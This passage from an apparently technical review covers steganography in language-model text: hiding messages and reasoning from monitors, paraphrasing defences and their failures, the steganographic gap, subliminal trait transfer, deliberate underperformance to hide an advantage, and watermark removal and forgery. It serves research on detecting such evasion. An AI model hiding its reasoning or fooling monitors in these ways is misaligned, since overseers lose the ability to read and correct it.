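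Anthropic later used the method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and colleagues tested its main assumption by hiding each applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications, using six kinds of hidden message. Nationality determined the correct decision. A reader who knew only the financial facts could be right about 70% of the time, while a trained decoder that could read the message was always right. Anwar and colleagues then paraphrased the summaries using two prompts, a light one adapted from Roger's and an aggressive one.

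| Where the message lay | Decoder accuracy on the original | After light paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96% to 100% | 61% to 74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50% to 84% | 38% to 52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95% to 100% |

The light paraphrase fully removed only one of the six messages. The aggressive one did better against messages hidden in formatting and wording, but it damaged 16% of the summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. Even when the summaries had no hidden message, aggressive paraphrasing lowered a decoder's accuracy on applications it should have rejected, from 67% to 59%. An investigator who saw only that drop might have wrongly reported hidden reasoning.

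A hidden message can therefore survive paraphrasing even if accuracy stays the same, and accuracy can drop even if there was no message. The result is still informative when the investigator has shown that the paraphraser removes the suspected kind of message and leaves ordinary content intact. Anwar and colleagues planted their messages by training on explicit examples, and codes that arise without such training may be messier and easier to disrupt.

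### Passing a message and reasoning through one

A model that can hide a message can't necessarily reason in secret. It only has to encode something it already knows to pass a message, but to reason through hidden text it must also read back what it has hidden, compute the next step and hide the result while writing a plausible answer to something else.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared these abilities. They gave models instructions and examples, trained them with rewards, or trained them on correct demonstrations. Under all three methods, the models readily learned to pass hidden messages and to reason in an illegible format that made no attempt to look innocent. Hidden reasoning was much harder:

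- With only instructions and examples, none of the eight models tested used hidden reasoning to beat its own accuracy without reasoning, when the text had an ordinary cover topic.
- With rewards, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to pass messages almost perfectly in about a hundred training steps. Its hidden reasoning was still only 69% accurate after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%.
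- With demonstrations, hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as messaging. Several models never learned it within the available budget.

In the failed attempts, the first few hidden values were correct and the rest were close to guesses. This suggests that the models computed a few steps internally and wrote them down, but didn't use the text to continue. Paraphrasing would not have disrupted this computation, because it didn't rely on the text.

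One important exception was a cover task with many repetitive and arbitrary choices, on which models learned hidden reasoning under all three methods. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 did so from instructions and examples alone. It tracked a hidden state through 24 steps with 92% accuracy, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. A much larger Qwen model learned to use a supplied code even when the reward depended only on its final answer.

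To check that successful models used the hidden text, Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value. Beyond the first three or four steps, no model returned to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others produced values that fit neither the original value nor the altered one. Together with the low accuracy without reasoning, this is good evidence that the computation depended on the text, though the altered text's unfamiliarity may also have contributed to the errors.

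These results suggest that secret reasoning is less imminent than demonstrations of hidden messaging imply. However, the tasks were simple, and Schulz and colleagues tested their strongest models only with instructions and examples, the weakest of the three methods. Stronger models have also appeared since then.

### Messages that a decoder misses or repeats

Even an investigator who knows the code can misjudge whether a message is present. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to hide short messages in 7,200 answers. In 168 cases, a model acting as decoder failed to recover the message, although a program could reconstruct it from the text. Given the same 158 texts and the same instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. When decoding fails, the text may therefore still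 contain a message that the decoder could not recover.

A successful attempt can also mislead. Tailor and colleagues edited texts that Gemini had decoded correctly and recorded whether its answer changed.

| Edit | Texts | Gemini returned the original message | Gemini returned the new message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message left unchanged | 60 | 59 | Not applicable |
| One character of the message changed | 58 | 44 | 4 |
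| Whole message replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 |

Gemini returned the original message in 98% of cases when it was still there and in 76% when one character had changed. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so getting the same reading again is weak evidence that the message is unchanged. Gemini may have been correcting an odd string to a familiar word. Its readout changed when the whole message was replaced but usually not when one character was, and an experiment with only one kind of edit would have missed this difference.

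### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues ask who finds a text useful, rather than whether it looks suspicious. The receiver is someone who may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know it. When a model is suspected of hiding its own reasoning, the model itself is the receiver.

The comparison relies on usable information, which is the improvement in a reader's best achievable score from seeing the text:

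usable information = best score with the text − best score without it.

The same text can contain different amounts of usable information for different readers. A message in French is useful to someone who reads French and useless to someone who reads only English. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information.

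Suppose both readers answer 100 multiple-choice questions, first without the text and then with it.

| Reader | Without the text | With the text | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 30 points. Dividing it by the receiver's 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, meaning three quarters of the text's value to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel. With 100 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 9 points if the four scores were independent, so a gap of 10 points could easily be noise.

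A weaker sentinel could score 30% without the text and 80% with it. It would still score lower than the receiver, but it would gain 50 points, so the gap would be −10. The method compares gains because a difference in final scores could reflect only a difference in general ability. If the receiver gains nothing from the text, there is no hidden advantage to find, and the normalised gap is undefined.

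### Validation experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models in which they had planted codes. As they made more of the reasoning unreadable to a sentinel of equal ability, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. In another experiment, they trained models to use private codes while tracking the state of a coin. The gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of the code, 0.29 when it had learned a related code, and about zero when both readers were the same model.

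The gap also shrank when the sentinel had more time to work out the code. A paraphraser trained to reduce the gap nearly eliminated it, mostly by making the text more useful to the sentinel while preserving its value to the receiver. This is better than destroying the information, because an overseer can then read what the model was using.

For the six kinds of message in the loan summaries, the gap was between 27 and 52 percentage points. It revealed even the two kinds carried by meaning, which paraphrasing had left almost untouched. However, one 52-point gap was partly due to the sentinel's difficulty with an unfamiliar style. The sentinel scored only 48% on those summaries but 65% after rewriting them in its own style, which reduced the gap to 35 points. A sentinel that handles a style poorly can therefore make ordinary text appear to contain a hidden message.

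The measure can also give a gap of zero when a text carries information it shouldn't. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write more favourable summaries for applicants of one nationality. Both readers could predict the decision from the tone with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The bias was not steganographic by this definition because any capable reader could use it, but a bank would still want to know about it.

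### What access the comparison needs

An investigator needs control of the suspected model, a trusted sentinel with similar abilities, and a task that has known answers and that the hidden content would help with. They must be able to save the suspicious text and show it to both readers, whose actions must be safe to test. The investigator doesn't need access to the model's weights, but someone who sees only a product's final answers can't run the comparison on its reasoning.

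Choosing the task is difficult because the investigator has to guess what the hidden content is for. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the readers had to solve the problem, but large when they had to tell whether the text mentioned being evaluated. Similarly, a message meant for use next month could have no effect on a test run today.

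A capable receiver might also hide its advantage by deliberately performing badly. Testing it against several sentinels makes this harder, because the receiver has no information about which score to match. So far, the method has detected only codes that researchers planted.

### Text that no test can distinguish

Some hidden messages leave no trace in the text for any test to find. Steganography is perfectly secure if texts with a message have exactly the same probability distribution as texts without one. Suppose a test flags every text in some set A. Then

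P(text in A given a message) = P(text in A given no message).

The left side is the test's power and the right side is its false positive rate. A test that flags 5% of ordinary texts therefore also flags 5% of those with a message, and its likelihood ratio is 1. If half the texts contain messages, its accuracy is

½ × power + ½ × (1 − false positive rate) = ½,

the same as guessing. The undetectable watermarks discussed earlier escape every efficient test, but this limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

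If text with a hidden message has the same distribution as text without one, rewriting it doesn't help detect the message. A paraphraser that doesn't know the secret treats both kinds of text alike, so the rewritten versions also have identical distributions. Any pattern of stability across a thousand paraphrases is then equally likely with or without a message.

The limit is strict only if the two distributions match exactly. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts, the best possible accuracy on an equal mixture is ½ + D/2. With D = 0.02, a test could reach 51% on a single text and do better with many independent ones. Anwar and colleagues report that perfectly secure schemes are feasible in practice because ordinary language allows so much choice.

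Observing the receiver avoids the limit because it adds evidence that isn't in the text. A paraphrase could destroy a perfectly secure message hidden in the wording, and the receiver's performance would then drop. The steganographic gap could also reveal the message, if the receiver uses that message during the test.

### Traits that only some models pick up

Subliminal learning is a harder case because no one has to intend a message, and a model picks it up during training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continued sequences of random-looking numbers. A filter kept only correctly formatted numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although its training data there included neither the instruction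 nor any other mention of cats.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that traits transfer from teacher to student as long as the two share a base model. The transfer depends mostly on a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and excluding those positions from training mostly removes it. A hidden signal should pass this kind of sensitivity test, but finding the positions requires models whose predictions can be compared.

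*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two models, OLMo and Qwen. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's favourite animal before and after training on the other model's numbers.

| Teacher's favourite | Qwen student, before and after | OLMo student, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0%, 1.2% | 1.5%, 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1%, 5.2% | 11.9%, 13.2% |
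| Tiger | 8.4%, 2.6% | 11.3%, 6.2% |

The largest increase was 1.3 percentage points, and four of the six rates fell. An investigator who used the wrong kind of student would conclude that the numbers contained no hidden message. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar dependence when a student learned only from a judge's scores, not its text. The student acquired the judge's trait from the scores, but the experiment detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model than the student.

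A shared base model isn't always enough for transfer. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. Transfer was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the prompt was the same in training and testing. When tested without a system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers.

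They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the training method. Their evidence is strong for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found reliable transfer in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI doesn't disclose. A shared base model isn't always necessary either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures. That study suggests that using numbers may be one reason earlier attempts to transfer traits between different models mostly failed.

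To test a suspicious dataset, an investigator can train one student on it and another on comparable data from a teacher without the suspected trait, then ask both the same questions. If their answers differ, that would be evidence of a hidden trait in the data. If they don't, the data might still affect a student with a different base model, training method or system prompt. The investigator also has to guess which trait to ask about.

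## False discoveries when many tests are run

An investigator who has to guess which hidden trait to ask about will usually ask about several, and every extra question gives noise another chance to look like a discovery. If each of m independent tests has a false positive rate α, all of them avoid a false positive with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

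1 − (1 − α)^m.

Suppose a provider gives each of a million users a separate watermark key and checks human-written texts against every key. If the false positive rate is one in a million per key, each text will produce one false match on average, and about 63% of texts will be falsely linked to at least one user.

The number of tests grows quickly because separate choices multiply. A detector that tries 1,000 keys, 16 payloads (messages the watermark might carry) and 100 windows of text runs 1.6 million tests. A researcher who trains three types of probe on 32 layers, at three token positions and on four datasets, runs 1,152 tests. At a 5% error rate, about 58 of them would succeed by chance if there were no signal to find. Trying synonyms, translation and typos as perturbations, then reporting whichever gave the cleanest result, triples the count.

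### Searching for a user or a message

Fernandez and colleagues trace a text to a user by running the detector with every key and keeping the lowest p-value, p. With M keys, the p-value for the whole search is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With a million users, keeping the overall false positive rate at one in a million requires a threshold of about one in a trillion for each key. Under the normal approximation, this raises the required score from 4.75 to 7.03. A green-list text with 64% green tokens, where chance would give 50%, would reach 4.75 at about 290 tokens and 7.03 at about 630.

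The correction lowers detection rates only slightly for long texts, but more for shorter ones. Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 watermarked texts each, averaging 149 tokens, then added users who had written nothing. At an overall false positive rate of one in a million, they traced 69% of green-list texts to the right user when there were ten users and 55% when there were 10,000.

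In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) studied what happens when a provider adds users without accepting more missed watermarks. Their detector compared the best score over all keys with a threshold. Going from 20 keys to 2,000 raised its average false positive rate from 17.8% to 29.5%. Both rates are far too high to justify accusing anyone, probably because Fu and Russell tuned the thresholds on mixtures of marked and unmarked text instead of fixing a strict error rate. Their theoretical bound, 1 − (1 − a)^K, at first grows roughly in proportion to the number of keys K and then levels off at 1, although they describe its growth as exponential.

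In their remedy, the dual watermark, some tokens carry a mark that all users share and the rest carry the user's own key. The detector checks for the shared mark first, which takes one test regardless of the number of users. In the main experiment, this cut the false positive rate from 23.1% to 10.9%. But fewer tokens were left to identify the user, so the share of texts with a fully correct result fell from 75.4% to 71.5%. A hybrid that also required a high score for at least one user showed no upward trend in false positives as the number of keys rose from 20 to 2,000.

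Searching for the place where a watermark begins has the same effect. In the undetectable scheme described earlier, the watermark starts only after an unmarked opening of unknown length. Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, adapt that scheme, try every possible starting point and keep the lowest p-value. For a text of L bits and a context of h bits, they calculate the global p-value as

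1 − (1 − p)^(L − h).

If the detector also tries N possible messages, Np replaces p. At 17 bits per token and a context of five tokens, a 200-token text has 3,315 starting points. A best p-value of one in a million then becomes 0.33%, or 5.2% with 16 possible messages. The starting points can reasonably be treated as independent here because the secret function produces fresh random numbers from each candidate opening. Windows that slide along a text under one fixed key share most of their tokens, so the formula would overstate the error for them.

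A larger number of possible messages can raise the chance of a false detection even when the detector never tries them one by one. In *LLM-Text Watermarking based on Lagrange Interpolation*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2025) encode a message as the slope and intercept of a line. Each block of tokens gives one point, and the detector looks for the line through the most points. Their toy example has 16 random points on a 256-by-256 grid, with lines defined in finite-field arithmetic. The chance that a particular line contains four or more of the points is at most about 1 in 2.4 million. But there are 65,536 eligible lines, so the chance that at least one of them contains four or more could be as high as 2.8%.

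### Picking the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. Suppose the test set has 53 positive and 53 negative items, and no layer contains any relevant information. The AUC of a useless probe then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√((53 + 53 + 1) / (12 × 53 × 53)) ≈ 0.056.

The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 32 independent useless layers therefore has an average AUC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.056, or about 0.62. That AUC would have a p-value of about 0.02 if only one layer had been tested.

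Real layers are not independent, because each one builds on the activations of the layer before. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the expected excess over 0.5 is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between layers | Average AUC of the best layer | Chance that some layer passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% |

Correlation between layers makes it less likely that the best layer scores well by chance, but it makes such a result more convincing when it occurs. If a useless layer happens to score 0.62, its neighbours will probably score well too. The smooth rise and fall across the middle layers can then look like a property of the model, even though it comes from the particular 106 items in the test set.

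### Corrections and when they hold

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 32 layers and an overall rate of 5%, each layer's result has to be significant at the 0.16% level, which here requires an AUC of about 0.67. The correction is valid however the tests are correlated, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. It is stricter than necessary when the tests largely repeat one another, and it doesn't guarantee the overall rate if the investigator undercounts the tests.

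A permutation test can account for the correlation. The investigator shuffles the labels, trains a probe at every layer on the same shuffled labels, and records only the highest AUC. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution of the maximum, which the investigator compares with the real maximum. With a correlation of 0.9, the 5% threshold would be about 0.63 instead of 0.67. The labels must be exchangeable when there is no signal, and the investigator must repeat every choice made with the real labels for each shuffle.

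A looser goal is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of false results among those accepted. This suits a first screening of many candidates. In the usual procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, the investigator ranks m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the chosen limit on the rate, and accepts the first k results. With 1,000 probes and q = 10%, accepting 40 requires the 40th p-value to be at most 0.004, and the investigator should expect up to about four of the 40 to be false. The guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, and a stricter version of the procedure covers any correlation. Controlling the false discovery rate does not suit a search for the user behind a text, because each false discovery means accusing the wrong person.

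An investigator with fresh data doesn't need a correction formula. If the investigator picks a layer on one set of items and tests it once on a second set, a useless layer goes back to an average AUC of 0.5, and an ordinary single test is valid. The second set works only once, because an investigator who dislikes the result and returns to pick another layer has made that set part of the search.

Fixing a plan in advance also reduces the number of tests to one, provided the plan names the layer, the perturbations, the score and the threshold. It can't make an invalid test valid, and readers still need to know what was tried before it. In the audit of Claude's watermark, for example, ten configurations had already detected nothing when the final plan was adopted.

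Testing repeatedly as data accumulate requires a different method. Someone who tests the accumulated data at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has a false positive rate of about 14%. An e-value allows this kind of stopping. It is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when there is no signal, so it then reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

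For a green-list watermark with half the vocabulary green, an investigator can start at 1 and multiply by 1.28 for each green token and by 0.72 for each red one. Without a watermark, the average factor is exactly 1, so the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whenever the investigator chooses to stop. For the earlier passage with 128 green tokens out of 200, the product is about 2,800, which gives a p-value of at most about 1 in 2,800. This is larger than the 4.6 in 100,000 from the exact test, which requires a length fixed in advance, because the running product allows stopping at any point. As with the z-score, the detector must skip repeated pairs. The average of e-values from different keys or layers is also an e-value, whatever their correlation.

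### Random concept directions

All these corrections except fresh data and e-values start from p-values or a null distribution that somebody has to get right. A test for image classifiers shows what happens otherwise. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, which measures whether a concept such as stripes influences a classifier's recognition of, say, zebras:

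1. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images. This gives a direction in the activations.
2. For each zebra picture, check whether a small step in that direction would raise the logit for "zebra".
3. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

Training on even a meaningless set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images each time. They expected a meaningful concept to give consistent scores across runs, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. They also applied a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

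This inference from stability has a gap. All 500 runs use the same striped images, so their agreement may come from those images. Random directions score 0.5 on average, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes, but a single one can score far from 0.5. If most zebra pictures respond alike to a change in activations, a random step will raise the logit for nearly all of them or nearly none. A concept that scores 0.8 in every run therefore differs significantly from 0.5, but random directions may often score that far from 0.5 too.

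*Explaining Explainability* (2024) tested the average score of the concept directions (usually 30) against the average for directions trained on random images, which gave a measured baseline instead of an assumed 0.5. The test still compares averages, so with enough runs even a small difference becomes statistically significant.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) applied TCAV's t-test to concepts that should not matter, such as colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. Every concept was significant, before and after Bonferroni correction. They also used a permutation test, which shuffled the labels of the concept images to produce null directions. Its false positive rates were 5% and 13% before correction and zero after. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates how widely null scores vary. They had only presumed that the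 concepts were irrelevant, so a few detections might have been real, but dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests can't fix p-values that are much too small.

The number of shuffles in a permutation test limits how many tests can be corrected for. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, so no result can pass a Bonferroni correction at 5% if more than 25 tests are run. Testing more layers therefore requires more shuffles.

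### The Bible code

A permutation test with a correct null distribution can still mislead if selection happened before the test. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) reported in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, published in *Statistical Science*, that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains hidden information about people who lived millennia after it was written. They searched for words spelled out by equally spaced letters and tested whether the names of famous rabbis lay close to their dates of birth or death when the text was laid out in rows.

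They took most of the precautions described above. After working with a first list of 34 rabbis, they drew up a new list of 32 and ran the test only on that. They compared the real pairing of rabbis and dates with 999,999 random pairings, and on the best of four statistics, only three random pairings did better. Multiplying that result by four, the Bonferroni correction, gave a p-value of 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000. They found no such effect in six control texts, including the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

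In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues traced the result to the list of names. A rabbi may be known by several nicknames, acronyms and spellings, and the list used fewer than half of those available. The researchers kept 83 of the names, removed 20 and added 29. The new list gave a p-value of one in a million in *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis.

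Sixteen yes-or-no choices allow 65,536 different lists. These lists overlap, so they are not independent tests, but someone choosing names to strengthen the result could do much better than a random search. One name strengthened the original result tenfold. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most to the result raised the p-value from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

The permutation test couldn't reveal this, because every random pairing used the same finished list. To be valid, it would have had to rebuild the list for each pairing with the same freedom of choice. The fresh sample didn't help either, since the rules settled which rabbis to include but left open what to call them. (McKay and colleagues also found faults in the permutation test itself, such as the real pairing yielding more word pairs than about 98% of random ones, but they couldn't show that these explained the result.)

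To look for signs that someone had used this freedom, McKay and colleagues changed the date formats and the distance formula, usually one detail at a time. Most of these perturbations weakened the result. Eight common date forms can be combined in 255 ways, and the combination in the original study was the best on two of their four measures. If the effect were real, there would be no reason to expect arbitrary changes to weaken it so much more often than they strengthened it. McKay and colleagues concluded that the data had been tuned in some way, but didn't speculate about how or quantify the evidence.

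Witztum replied that rules had governed the original names and that the *War and Peace* list broke them. McKay and colleagues answered that most of these rules first appeared nine or ten years after the lists. A replication that doesn't depend on this argument is better evidence. A historian who had not seen the original names compiled his own for the same 32 rabbis. The lowest of the four p-values was 0.233 for these names, 0.404 for 26 new rabbis, and 0.254 in a third attempt that followed the practices of the first list. After McKay and colleagues pointed out differences in style and the historian revised his names, the corrected p-value was 0.066, still far above 1 in 60,000.

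### Dropping the candidates that fail

Checking that a result is stable does not make up for failing to report how many tests were run. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 useless probes and 50 of them pass a test at the 5% level. The researcher then rewords the test items but keeps most of their content, so perhaps 40% of those 50 probes pass again, which leaves 20. The stability check helps by reducing the false positive rate per probe from 5% to 2%. But a paper that describes one of the 20 and omits the other 999 probes still presents a chance result as a robust finding.

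Leaving failed perturbations out of a report can produce a false discovery, just as leaving out failed probes can. If each of ten rewordings has a 50% chance of leaving a meaningless readout unchanged, about five will do so. Reporting only those five makes the readout look perfectly stable.

To correct for this, the researcher can include the stability check when computing the null distribution. This means repeating the entire search on shuffled labels, including the rewording and the removal of unstable probes, and counting how often at least one stable probe remains. In this example one would remain almost every time, so finding one is no evidence of a signal. If the researcher chose the rewordings by judgement, a program can't repeat that step, so the researcher has to fix the choice beforehand or test it on new data.

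### One test on each of many texts

Checking a million texts with one key is a different problem from checking one text with a million keys. Suppose a university runs 100,000 essays through a detector that has a 1% false positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a marked essay. The table shows how the results depend on the number of marked essays and the number of independent keys the university tries on each essay.

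| Marked essays | Keys per essay | Marked essays flagged | Unmarked essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 20 | About 9,200 | About 16,400 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

With 20 keys, an unmarked essay has an 18% chance of being flagged instead of 1%. A threshold of 0.05% per key would bring that chance back to 1%, but the detector would miss more marked essays.

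When only 100 essays are marked, the problem is the low base rate, or share of marked essays, as in the earlier example of 100,000 texts. The error rate isn't inflated, because each unmarked essay has the stated 1% chance of being flagged. The university needs a stricter threshold or other evidence about each student. Controlling the false discovery rate across the essays would help set that threshold, because it limits the share of flagged essays that are unmarked, which a correct p-value for each essay does not.

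## When an adversary can produce the stability

Stricter thresholds and corrections for multiple testing guard against inputs that pass the test by chance, but not against inputs someone has made to pass it. The p-value of a watermark score is the chance of a score at least that high in text whose writer knew nothing about the key, so it doesn't apply to a forger who has learned which words the key favours. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the calibrated false positive rate, which the provider sets, from the chance that an attacker's text triggers the detector, which the attacker can raise.

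Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 passages, of which 100 come from a watermarked model, 20 carry a forged watermark and 9,880 are ordinary writing. The detector flags 90% of the genuine watermarks, 80% of the forgeries and 0.1% of the ordinary writing, which amounts to 90 genuine passages, 16 forged ones and about 10 ordinary ones. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.003% would remove nearly all the ordinary passages, but forgeries that score well above the threshold would remain. Even if the stricter threshold still caught the same 90 genuine passages, about 15% of the flagged passages would be forged.

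Suppose 1% of unmarked texts keep a stable readout under twenty rewordings. That rate applies only to texts that nobody adjusted to pass the test. An adversary who knows the rewordings can aim for a text that survives all of them. Stability may then still help distinguish marked text from ordinary text, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a mark is genuine or forged, because the likelihood ratio between the two is about 1.

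### Removal, forgery and training against a probe

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish forgery from removal in *AI-generated Image Detection*. In removal, someone alters an AI-generated image so that the detector classifies it as an ordinary one. Removal makes negative results less informative, and forgery does the same to positive results.

Both attacks change only the input. Someone who controls a model's training can instead change the model, for example by rewarding it when a probe on its activations gives the desired reading. This change is in the weights, so rewording the questions doesn't remove it, and the misleading reading may be stable. Controls collected before the training no longer show how the probe behaves on the trained model. Attackers similarly trained a backdoored image classifier to pass STRIP's stability test. Truth probes can give stable but wrong readings even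 without an adversary, so an investigator should keep the probe out of training and check it on labelled examples from the final model.

Text watermarks are often easy to remove. Jovanović and colleagues found that an ordinary paraphrasing program removed SynthID-Text's mark in more than 90% of attempts while keeping the meaning. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 SynthID texts in which the detector had first found it. The detector, from an open-source version of SynthID, also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), although nobody had tried to forge the mark.

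### How hard SynthID-Text is to forge

A forgery is useful to an attacker only if it passes the detector and reads well. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a forging method whose text the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the time. The success rate fell to 47% to 64% when the text also had to meet a quality standard. The method relied on access to the model's token scores, which a provider can withhold.

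Jovanović and colleagues applied a similar standard to SynthID-Text in December 2024. They counted a forgery as successful if GPT-4 rated the text highly and the detector accepted it as watermarked at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their attack learned from 30,000 answers by a watermarked Llama 2 model, without access to the key. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against earlier green-list schemes but only 4% against SynthID-Text.

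Each part of SynthID-Text's design lowered the attacker's success rate. A longer context brought it down to 15%, because the attacker had to learn preferences for many more combinations of words. Tournament sampling reduced it to 9%, and the rule that leaves repeated contexts unmarked reduced it to 4%. The longer context was also the main reason the watermark was easy to remove.

A 4% success rate is low for an attack, but it is forty times the stated false positive rate, and an attacker can try repeatedly. Tripling the number of collected answers raised the success rate to 15%. The Bayesian detector, which learns what the model's own watermarked text looks like, cut the stronger attack's success rate to 5%.

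Forgeries can leave traces too. Jovanović and colleagues ran a separate test for forgery on 2,000 forged texts, and it detected them reliably when it had enough text from the same forger. The test gives an examiner evidence that distinguishes a forged watermark from a genuine one, which a high watermark score can't provide.

They left open whether a different kind of attack would do better. A year later, *DITTO* (2025) reported forged text that scored about as high on a SynthID detector as genuinely watermarked text. The paper measured fluency separately, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 4%. They still weaken the case that SynthID-Text is hard to forge. None of these experiments tested the keys or detectors that Google and Anthropic use in their products.

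### AudioWMD

Some detectors use stability itself as evidence. In *VoxWatermark* (2026), Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues describe AudioWMD, which tries to recognise watermarks in speech without a key or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It works in three steps:

1. Take a five-second clip and make seven randomly altered variants.
2. Give all eight versions to a neural network, which returns a confidence score for each.
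3. Summarise the scores in five numbers and feed these to a logistic regression, which decides whether the clip is marked.

The five numbers are the average score, the standard deviation, the range, the share of versions classified as marked, and the share classified differently from the original clip. The regression learns a weight for each from examples, so nobody has to assume that stable scores indicate a watermark.

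The researchers trained AudioWMD on 30,600 clean clips and 30,600 clips marked with six schemes. They tested it on three schemes not used in training, with speech in other languages (test set 1) and speech from another collection of English accents (test set 2). The table compares its AUC with that of WMD, an earlier detector that scores each clip once.

| Test | AudioWMD | WMD |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, familiar schemes and speech | 0.883 | 0.720 |
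| Test set 1, no attack | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Test set 2, no attack | 0.632 | 0.579 |
| Test set 1, ordinary distortions | 0.543 | 0.513 |
| Test set 2, ordinary distortions | 0.532 | 0.531 |
| Test set 1, white-box attack | 0.772 | 0.486 |
| Test set 2, white-box attack | 0.700 | 0.412 |

AudioWMD was better than WMD on new schemes and speech, but its results were poor. With the threshold chosen in validation, it found only 9% of the marked clips in test set 1 and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. In test set 2 it found 31% and wrongly flagged 15%, a ratio of about 2. Background noise and compression brought both detectors close to guessing. Sedaghati and colleagues don't report how AudioWMD's neural network performs on a single version of each clip, so its advantage over WMD may not come entirely from the stability features.

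White-box attackers know the inner workings of their target. Surprisingly, AudioWMD did better under these attacks than without them. This may be because the attacks left traces that made the eight scores vary in a recognisable way. As the paper describes them, the attacks targeted each watermark's own decoder, not AudioWMD, so the result doesn't show how AudioWMD would perform against someone who knew its five features and tried to imitate the right pattern.

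Black-box attackers see only a detector's outputs. Under one such attack, which tried to hide the watermark, AudioWMD's detection rate on marked clips fell to 3.9% in test set 1, while WMD detected 96.1%. In test set 2 the figures were 2.5% and 100%. Drawing the variants at random therefore didn't protect AudioWMD from this attack. AudioWMD did better than WMD under a different black-box attack in test set 1 (77.3% against 40.6%), so neither detector was consistently safer. These percentages count only marked clips and don't show how many clean clips each detector would flag under the same attacks.

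### What a smoothed detector guarantees

A smoothed detector comes with a mathematical guarantee that small changes can't reverse its decision, whoever makes them. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, built one for a 30-bit image watermark:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1.
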